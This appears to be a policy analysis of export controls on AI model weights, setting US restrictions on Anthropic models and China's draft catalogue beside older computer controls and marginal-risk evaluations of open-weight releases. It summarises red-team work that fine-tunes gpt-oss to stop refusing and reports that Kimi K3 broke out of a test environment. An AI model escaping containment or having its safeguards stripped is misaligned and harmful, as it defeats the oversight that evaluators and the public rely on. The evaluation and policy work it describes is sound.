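Commerce published neither letter, and nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, so outsiders had trouble telling what was still in force. On 6 July 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen, listed the withdrawal of the American order among the week's news. But National Law Review reported after 16 July that Anthropic could still offer Mythos only to approved American institutions.

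### The legal grounds

Lutnick cited two grounds, according to Mondaq. The first was a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

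The reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but BIS had never used that ground to require licences for every foreigner in every country. Officials could reply that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account in Toronto as easily as in Beijing. This helps explain a wide control, but is a weaker explanation for covering the Canadian employees of ordinary customers. One such customer sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

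Lutnick also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, contrary to three BIS advisory opinions on remote access from between 2009 and 2014. His letter, unlike the 2025 rule, controlled access to models whose weights never left Anthropic.

Lutnick named two products and set no performance threshold, so another developer could not work out from the letter whether its model would need a licence. On 26 June a second American company released its newest models only to a "small group of trusted partners", at the government's request. Mondaq suggests that BIS could instead have described the worrying capabilities in technical terms and put them in a holding category of the control list, so every developer would know whether its model was covered.

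### Whether Chinese models were a substitute

Commerce also published no finding on whether foreigners could get the same capability elsewhere. The two obvious alternatives were Chinese models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Evaluators at NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department, judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at its release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked ahead of Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard, but it was released on 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 had returned. Of the two, only GLM-5.2 could have replaced Anthropic's models while they were switched off.

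GLM-5.2 was clearly available in fact, since anyone could download it. Kimi K3 was a less certain case in July, because Moonshot had promised to publish its weights by the 27th but had not yet done so.

Quantity is hardly a problem either, because people can copy a file as often as they like and need only enough computing power to run it.

Both developers are foreign, but that may not satisfy the source element. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, and in 2025 BIS claimed authority over some foreign weights on the basis of such training. A strict official could have rejected the Chinese models on this element, but doing so would have made no practical difference because the U.S. government cannot recall published weights.

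The public evidence is weakest on quality. The capability at issue was finding and exploiting software flaws, but NIST assessed GLM-5.2's overall performance and judged it level with an American model about six months older. A coding leaderboard measures a related skill, but many competent programmers have never found a serious security flaw.

Later events show that attackers can use Chinese models. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries, and that Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither incident shows that the models were comparable to Mythos 5. But a criminal may find a weaker model more useful than a better one if it runs on his own computer, where no company can monitor or block his requests.

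A claim of foreign availability for this capability would therefore probably have failed on quality. Commerce could have tested this, since its evaluators were already comparing Chinese and American models. A published result would have supported the licence requirement better than the letter did.

Customers who used Fable 5 for ordinary work, such as writing routine code or summarizing documents, could however switch to a Chinese model, and many businesses already used them. National Law Review put the Chinese share at roughly 61 per cent of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. The control covered the whole model although the concern was only its hacking capability, so American suppliers risked losing unrelated business. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if Washington could turn the models off overnight, it would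 hurt the American companies too.

### China's draft catalogue

Four months later, on 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed their own controls in Announcement No. 48. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

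Two of the entries cover the capability that had worried Washington. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ministries would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and disguises it from detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would also require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws above specified benchmarks. Unlike Lutnick, the ministries described a class of technology that exporters could compare their products with.

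For large models in general, exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code, architecture and other core technology of any model that meets one of three conditions:

1. its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same line as in the 2025 American rule;
2. it has at least two trillion parameters (a parameter is roughly one of the numbers that make up the weights);
3. it ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

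No Chinese model met the first condition when the ministries proposed it. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, met the second condition, which is based on the number of parameters. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each task, so a parameter threshold covers some models that an operations threshold does not. But a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just below two trillion parameters.

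The ministries did not say whose rankings would count for the third condition. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it, and rankings often differ.

Suppose a Chinese developer has a model called Maple, with 1.2 trillion parameters and 2 × 10²⁵ training operations. In January it ranks eighth in the world at coding, so the developer needs a licence to send the weights to a foreign customer. By June a dozen better models have appeared. If Maple is no longer in any top ten, the developer can send the same weights without a licence. If Maple had 2.1 trillion parameters, the developer would still need one.

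This rolling threshold follows the best models in the world, whether or not anyone can download them, whereas Note 2 in the American rule followed the best published model. Maple could therefore need a licence in January even if a better model were already free to download. The 1991 proposal to control the top few per cent of computers also failed to account for availability. The Chinese ministry also promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to the spokesperson's answers in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), but it gave no schedule or test for doing so.

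### Whether publishing weights counts as an export

One part of Announcement No. 48 took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue is in force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement also covers exports already under way. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists four cases: transferring ownership of a technology abroad, licensing its use abroad, letting a foreign party take over its owner, and anything else the ministry specifies. ChinaTalk found no such requirement in earlier revisions.

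The ministries excluded technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. This exclusion covers weights that people can already download, but it leaves unclear whether the controls apply to weights that a developer is about to publish.

The ministry's answers suggest that a first publication does count as an export when the model meets one of the three conditions. The spokesperson listed open-source release among the exports that would get an automatic licence, more or less on filing, and it would not need a licence if it were not an export. On the registration form, exporters also have to describe any export made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer,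 MiniMax, had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing.

The draft would treat the same restricted model differently depending on how it reaches foreigners:

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or personal computers | Not covered |
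| Runs the full model on its own servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer | Export, even if the developer keeps the intellectual property |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Apparently an export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Leaves weights online that it has already published | Not covered |

The automatic licence covers only technologies in the restricted category, so it would not help a developer whose model falls under a ban, such as the one on models trained on what China classes as "core data". It is also unclear how automatic the licence would be. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute doubts that anyone yet knows what immediate clearance means in practice. He thinks the new paperwork could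 delay or prevent deals in which foreign cloud companies host the best Chinese models.

A developer that publishes its model before the catalogue is final puts it in the public domain and outside the control. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish quickly.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Ding and Anderson still described the controls as a proposal a day later, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

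### Availability that a government can withdraw

Before any ban was in force, Chinese developers were changing what they released. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before publishing it in early November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba announced its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with the draft, and the timing fits. But the draft would have let Alibaba publish the weights almost automatically unless the model fell under a ban, and a company can make more money from a model that customers cannot run themselves, so the draft may not be the main reason.

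The supply of Chinese models also depends on US policy. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already late with its next model, GLM-5.5, when the November rule on foreign data centres came into force. One source told Reuters that the rule could push the release into 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing power. Both estimates come from anonymous sources with an interest in the rule. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek were working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips, and he thought it would be clear in 2027 whether that works.

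Foreign governments could also restrict the supply of computers, as Japan did with supercomputers, but AT-class machines came from too many countries for one government to cut off the supply. Advanced AI models come from far fewer. By one count cited in National Law Review, the 50 top-ranked models are all American or Chinese, and the best French developer is not at the frontier. If Beijing refuses a few licences, much of the foreign supply of new open weights could disappear.

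New Chinese limits on releasing model weights would not affect models already released. GLM-5.2 will remain on computers around the world whatever the Chinese ministry decides, and anyone who has it can copy it for others. An official can therefore say that its capabilities are already available, but any claim about next year's models is a forecast of what Chinese companies will be able to train and what Beijing will let them publish.

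An American developer might decide in December to publish a model's weights in March because a Chinese company has promised an equally capable open model in January. If Beijing refuses the licence, or the Chinese company cannot get enough chips to finish, the American model will be the first that capable that anyone can download. The developer can cancel the release until it publishes the weights, but cannot undo it afterwards.

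## Testing whether an open-weight release adds to what is already available

Once a rival's weights are public, a developer can run both models and compare them instead of relying on forecasts. The comparison should show the *marginal risk* of the release, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. This idea took its present form in 2024, first in an academic paper and then in a US government report.

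### Where the idea came from

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues tried to explain why researchers disagreed so sharply about open-weight models. The 25 authors came from universities, non-profits and companies, including Meta, which published open models. They argued that many warnings about these models did not compare them with what was already available. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but people can also find such information on the internet.

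They adapted a method that computer security specialists use to analyse threats. It has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
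6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The paper checked seven earlier studies against these steps and judged six incomplete. It found those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

They also judged the marginal risk low for tools that find software flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use models too, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could adapt an open image model to a particular person and run it on a laptop, and existing defences were weak.

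The first judgment dates from early 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026, hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries.

The government report came later in 2024 from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. President Biden had ordered a study of open-weight models the year before. In one chapter, NTIA's *Background*, officials counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

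1. It is greater for open-weight models than for comparable closed ones.
2. It is greater for these advanced models than for other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

Officials added that this "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" whenever equally unsafe systems exist. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting open weights for now, but recommended that the government monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting them later. According to a summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, one thing to monitor was how long open models took to gain the abilities of leading closed ones.

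### Marginal risk beside foreign availability

Marginal risk and foreign availability both start from what people can already get, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Foreign availability | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One controlled product and one destination | One kind of misuse |
| Compared with | An equivalent foreign product | Open models, closed models and ordinary tools |
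| Must the source be foreign? | Yes | No |
| Supply needed | Enough to meet a country's military needs | No fixed amount |
| Defences | Not considered | Considered twice, as they are and as they could be |
| Consequence | Officials must lift the control, unless the President keeps it | None prescribed |

Kapoor and colleagues begin by asking who would use a model and for what, a question GAO had asked repeatedly about computers since 1998. The legal test for computer exports never required an answer, but it did give a definite result, whereas two people can agree on a model's marginal risk and still disagree about releasing it.

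Weak evidence also has opposite effects in the two settings. Officials who applied the legal test started with a control in place, so a poorly documented claim of availability left the computer under control. Publishing weights requires no American licence, so a developer can go ahead if researchers cannot show that the release would add risk. The six incomplete studies therefore helped the case for openness.

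### What OpenAI tested before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe tests they ran on the larger model before the release.

An attacker who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues therefore thought that refusal rates, which other developers had reported for their open models, were a poor measure of the danger. To simulate an attacker, they trained a copy of the model they were assessing until it almost never refused, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch.

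They compared the results with those of three open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent the most a determined user might get out of the public version.

| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
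| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Diagnosing errors in unpublished protocols | Set by 12 biologists with doctorates | Worse | Significantly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include them.

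The cybersecurity tests required the model to break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text, and to attack five simulated computer networks. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on either kind of test, and neither o3 nor gpt-oss completed any of the networks without hints. The extra training made little difference, because the model mostly failed at general skills such as managing its time and using its tools. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

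They gave two reasons for thinking the release acceptable. First, OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. Second, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier, and said that this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

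The second reason applies only to biology. In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, so the case for release there depended on the model being weak, regardless of what other models people could download.

Even in biology, the results vary more than the conclusion suggests. The one test on which gpt-oss clearly beat the other open models used procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that could not be found online. A model cannot pass it by recalling published text, so it is probably the best of the four measures of practical help. An official who applied the 1979 test strictly might have concluded that the available models were not of comparable quality.

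However, Wallace and colleagues gave the extra training only to their own model. The Chinese models would presumably have improved with it too, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. They also admitted that their tests were noisy and mostly used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and warned that a series of small steps could still bring open models to a dangerous level.

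### What safety policies allow when others have released first

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model needs extra safeguards. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm rigorously that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

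The clause lets OpenAI release a model with weaker safeguards than its policy otherwise requires. The third condition is in effect a marginal risk test, and the framework has a section with that title. The first two resemble the written determination that Congress required from the Commerce Department. But Commerce had to consult the Defense Department, which could appeal to the President, whereas OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording may change.

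The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also compares models with one another. Developers that sign the code normally have to bring in independent evaluators, but they can skip this if they show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The comparison includes benchmark performance. Developers of a "similarly safe or safer" model also don't have to publish summaries of its safety documents, as the *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

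A developer can use the European exemption only by pointing to a model that has passed an assessment, so a dangerous model on a public website would not help it. OpenAI's clause depends on the dangerous model, so one careless release could lead a second company to relax its rules.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Government evaluators now measure availability by the age of the closed model that an open model matches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards agency NIST that had assessed GLM-5.2, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

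CAISI treats models like students in an exam, estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. It assumes that a model solves a task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI chooses the estimates that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and uses each model's estimated ability as its score.

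On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, then among the best American models, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures put the same model, V4 Pro, about level with American models only two months old. DeepSeek chose its own benchmarks, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included two tests whose tasks are not public. V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a well-known science test and 97 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 91 and 92 per cent for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent.

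The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. It puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks and longer simulated attacks on networks. Attacking one of the networks, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

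| Open model | Tests | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US, five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK, simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | US, four subjects (no abstract reasoning) | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
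| GLM-5.2 | US, hacking only | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 |

The two governments' estimates agree closely where they tested the same thing, at four months for GLM-5.2 on hacking. Most of the remaining difference between estimates comes from the choice of tasks. Open models do better on short problems than on long attacks that require planning, though AISI considered its network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks.

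A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. An open model six months behind them is much further behind in ability than one that trailed by six months when progress was slower. AISI would not predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

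The lag may be shorter for an attacker, because CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the American models' abilities with their outer safeguards switched off, while the public gets them with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software.

These measurements take time, and people make claims before the results are ready. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, four days after Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. Within a week, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it could work independently as well as models like Opus 4.8. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its unpublished programming test. Anyone who cited GLM-5.2 in June as proof that the restriction was pointless would have been relying on the early claims.

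### Parity on a single dangerous task

Suppose an existing open model scores 50 in each of CAISI's five subjects, and a developer wants to publish a new one that scores 45 in four of them and 70 in cybersecurity. Both average 50, so comparing averages would suggest that the release adds nothing, even though it would give hackers a model that scores 20 points higher in cybersecurity.

Conversely, an open model can trail badly on average but already be able to do what officials fear. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the leading American models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking a web browser's software, K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, it reached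 step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models.

Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it initial access.

An attacker who can keep trying does not need a high success rate. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance and the attempts are independent, 22 of them give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The best closed model, which succeeded in seven of ten attempts, would need two attempts for about the same chance. One success in ten is too little data to estimate the true rate well, and real networks, unlike the simulated one, have defenders who might notice the first few failures. With those cautions, the gap between the models looks more like a difference in time, money and the risk of detection than in what an attacker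 can eventually do.

The success rate matters to a developer that wants to cite Kimi K3 as its baseline. If the developer's own model completes the network in one of ten attempts, releasing it adds little on this task, but if it succeeds in seven of ten, releasing it adds a lot, even though both models can complete the network.

### How far to rely on the comparison

NTIA used this comparison because it keeps officials from restricting open models more tightly than other products that are just as risky. Nearly everyone who advised the agency on the point agreed, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Companies that publish weights have an interest in a test that discounts the risk from whatever is already public, but a health security centre does not. It is also hard to see how anyone could estimate the effect of a release without asking what people can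 do now.

NTIA pointed out, however, that researchers mostly study models after release, so proof that a model should have stayed closed may appear only when its weights can no longer be withdrawn. Wallace and colleagues partly solved this by attacking their own model before release, when OpenAI could still have cancelled it. Their method depends on the developer trying hard to make its model dangerous, and a company in a hurry to publish has little reason to try hard.

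The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. Wallace and colleagues counted a closed model, o3, as something attackers could already use. But the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models in June 2026. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that nobody should assume closed models' safeguards work, since users often get round them. Both points are right, and whether a given closed model belongs in the baseline depends on how well its safeguards hold up, which evaluators can test.

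Small tests make it harder to tell models apart. The test of unpublished protocols has 52 questions, so the score of a model that gets half of them right in a single run has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A developer that runs few questions is therefore more likely to find its model "within noise" of a rival's. Results from outside evaluators with larger, unpublished tests would be more convincing, and the six-month difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's suggests how much that could matter.

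Benchmark scores also omit the cost of running a model. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If a new open model were no more capable than existing ones but far cheaper to run, its scores would show no gain, even though a criminal could afford many more attempts with it.

Kapoor and colleagues did not intend their steps to decide whether a model should be released. The steps do not weigh the added risk against the benefits of openness. They also cover only known kinds of misuse, so a model can pass every comparison and still have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test.

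## What the cases share and where model weights differ from computers

The table compares nine cases in chronological order. For computers and chips, the last column is about military use, and for AI models it is about any dangerous use.

| Case | Measure | What counted as available | Who judged | How the line moved | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-class computers, 1989 | Quality, source and quantity of foreign machines | Machines from sellers outside CoCom | Commerce, over Defense's objections | Decontrol came five years after IBM's launch | Outside the test; Defense raised it |
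| Computer rule, 1996 | CTP | Machines too common to control | Commerce and Defense, using the Stanford study | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in Russia and China | American uses only |
| Later increases, to 2002 | CTP | Machines companies expected to sell widely | The President, reporting to Congress | 27-fold in six years for the same buyers | Partial lists of American uses |
| New formula, 2006 | APP | Chinese clusters of ordinary processors | Commerce and other agencies | At least 12-fold for one type of server, then fixed for five years | Selected examples |
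| AI chips, 2022–2026 | TPP and density | Nothing at first; later, what Huawei might make | BIS and the White House | Fixed limit, but case-by-case review up to 4.4 times that level since January 2026 | Chinese military uses, in general terms |
| Model weights rule, 2025 | Training operations | The best published model | Exporters, or BIS if asked | Stayed at 10²⁶; never enforced | Weapons and hacking, in general terms |
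| gpt-oss release, 2025 | Scores on dangerous tasks | Other open models and OpenAI's o3 | The developer | Moves with each new release | Tests in biology and hacking |
| Letters to Anthropic, 2026 | None; the letters named two models | No published finding | The Commerce Secretary | Partly relaxed after two weeks | One hacking ability |
| China's draft catalogue, 2026 | Operations, parameters or rank | Not considered, except for technology already public | Two ministries | The rank condition moves with each new model | Separate entries for hacking tools |

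### Disputed evidence and vague terms

People disputed the evidence in nearly every case. Much of it came from companies with a stake in the outcome. Computer makers supplied the forecasts behind the 2002 increase, and OpenAI tested its own model. Some of the rest was secret, like the sales data behind the Stanford study, so outsiders could not check it.

Officials also seldom defined the terms that decided the outcome. In the 1980s agencies argued over "sufficient quantity", and a decade later GAO could not find out what "widely available" meant. In 2025 BIS asked exporters to compare their models with the best published model on widely used benchmarks, without naming the benchmarks. Such vagueness helped Defense stall findings in the 1980s, but around 2000 it helped the White House raise thresholds quickly.

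With computers, officials studied availability much more closely than the harm they wanted to prevent, although Congress had asked for both. The text of the 1979 Act in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* let Commerce raise performance levels every year, but required the regulations to take account of "the anticipated needs of the military of controlled countries". The officials who raised the thresholds from 1999 to 2002 relied mostly on what companies expected to sell. This is easier to find out than military needs, because manufacturers advertise their products and foreign laboratories don't disclose which warheads they hope to simulate.

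In the AI cases, officials have instead said more about harm than about foreign availability. When BIS explained its chip controls, it described how foreign armed forces would use AI for planning, logistics, radar and jamming, and the June 2026 letters concerned a specific hacking ability. But BIS named no foreign model to support its threshold for weights in 2025, and Commerce published no comparison with Chinese models in 2026. Only the gpt-oss tests measured both availability and harm, and the company that wanted to release the model judged the results.

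### One buyer or every buyer

An exporter who sells six computers to an oil company supplies only that company, while a developer who publishes a model's weights makes them available to anyone with an internet connection. A one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to send over a line that carries one gigabit a second. If everyone who has the file keeps sending it to one new person at a time at that speed, one copy becomes 4,096 in about 27 hours. American officials took 21 months, from late 1997 to August 1999, to clear about that many powerful computers for Russia, China and the other tier 3 countries.

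Showing that published weights are already available is much easier than showing the same for a computer. But a developer who publishes first creates a worldwide supply in a day, which no computer exporter could do.

Weights still need computers to run them, and officials can count chips. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs two terabytes of memory, the combined memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule limited most countries to a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, unless their data centres had special approval.

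This reply holds for large-scale use. An army that wants a model to serve 100,000 analysts needs many chips, and chip controls can slow it down. The reply is much weaker when a single run is enough to do harm. An attacker can rent the hardware for a day, and AISI's cost estimates for a long simulated network attack ranged from $1.19 to $85.

### Choosing who gets it

Licences let officials treat countries differently. The 1996 rule sorted countries into four tiers, and the 2025 rule made finer distinctions. Under its data-centre programme, companies from the United States and 18 allies could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. BIS never enforced these limits, but a government could have applied them because data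 centres have fixed locations.

A developer who publishes weights cannot choose who gets them. The licence may forbid military use or use in a particular country, but it restrains only people willing to obey it.

Choosing destinations didn't work very well for computers in the 1990s either, which supports the analogy with model weights. American machines reached a Russian weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute. But each diversion involved a few machines, and officials could keep the rest of the trade under control. Controlling the rest may not help with model weights, because a single diverted file can be copied for everyone else who wants it.

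Open release also has the advantage of treating countries equally. BIS left Poland and Portugal off its list of allies in 2025, but a Polish hospital could download an open model to check its software for flaws without US government permission. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly argues for preserving a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools can spread widely. Whether this benefit outweighs the loss of control depends on what the model can do. The case for release is much stronger for the ability to find software flaws, which defenders also need, than for the ability to make pathogens.

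### Taking it back

Congress assumed that officials could reverse a decision to lift controls on a computer. Under the 1979 Act, Commerce could not require a licence "during the period of such foreign availability". If the foreign factory closed, Commerce could restore the requirement, at least for later sales. Machines already abroad would age and need parts, and Congress let Commerce consider spare parts and maintenance when judging a foreign product. In its 2025 chip limits, BIS stopped counting chips that had failed or gone missing.

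Weights do not wear out, and anyone who has a copy can use them without further help from the developer. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a terrorist organization that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain "permanent access" to everything the model can do.

The contrast is limited in practice because officials seldom got computers back. China returned one, and Russia only moved its machines to another building. The threat to withhold parts was also limited, because the U.S. Code generally barred Commerce from requiring individual licences for parts that replaced others one for one in a lawfully exported machine.

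Models go out of date faster than computers did. A leading model may be ordinary within a year, so the harm from a mistaken release might shrink on its own. This is largely true when the concern is a country that wants the best model. It is partly true of hacking, because defenders can run the same model and fix the vulnerabilities it finds. It is least true of biology, because a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen will be just as useful for that in five years, even if much better models exist by then.

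A supplier can keep some control after publishing weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give weights away to sell the services around them and make customers dependent. The supplier could later withdraw those services, which would hurt businesses that rely on them but not a criminal who runs the model on his own machine.

### Changing it afterwards

A writer in Just Security points out that a person with the weights can use a model without restrictions, alter it for malicious purposes, or study it to build a competitor. Someone with the weights can also connect the model to better tools, such as software that lets it run programs and keep notes during a long task.

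The analogy fits best for changes made after release, since computer buyers modified their machines too. GAO wanted Commerce to rate each computer by the highest performance it could reach after upgrades, and OpenAI in effect rated gpt-oss the same way. But a manufacturer knows how many processors a cabinet will hold, while nobody knows the upper limit for a model, because a test in 2025 could only measure what that year's training methods and tools could get out of it.

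Developers can answer that later improvements will also help the older open models and so leave the gap between them and the new one unchanged, but whether it stays the same depends on how it is measured. Suppose an old model completes a dangerous task in 2 per cent of attempts and a new one in 4 per cent. If a tool multiplies both models' odds of success by ten, the old model will succeed about 17 per cent of the time and the new one about 29 per cent. The ratio of their odds stays the same, but the gap in their success rates grows from two percentage points to about twelve.

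### States and individuals

Computer export controls were mainly aimed at governments, not at individuals with one computer at home. Individuals can also get open weights, and Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with enough computing power can use them however they like, including for cyberattacks.

This changes what "available" means. The Soviet government could send buyers to Taipei, and a major intelligence service can probably find or steal a model that is hard to get, but a lone criminal takes whatever is easiest to get. A model can therefore be available to every government that matters and still be out of reach for most of the people who might misuse it. Its availability to governments is not enough to justify a public release.

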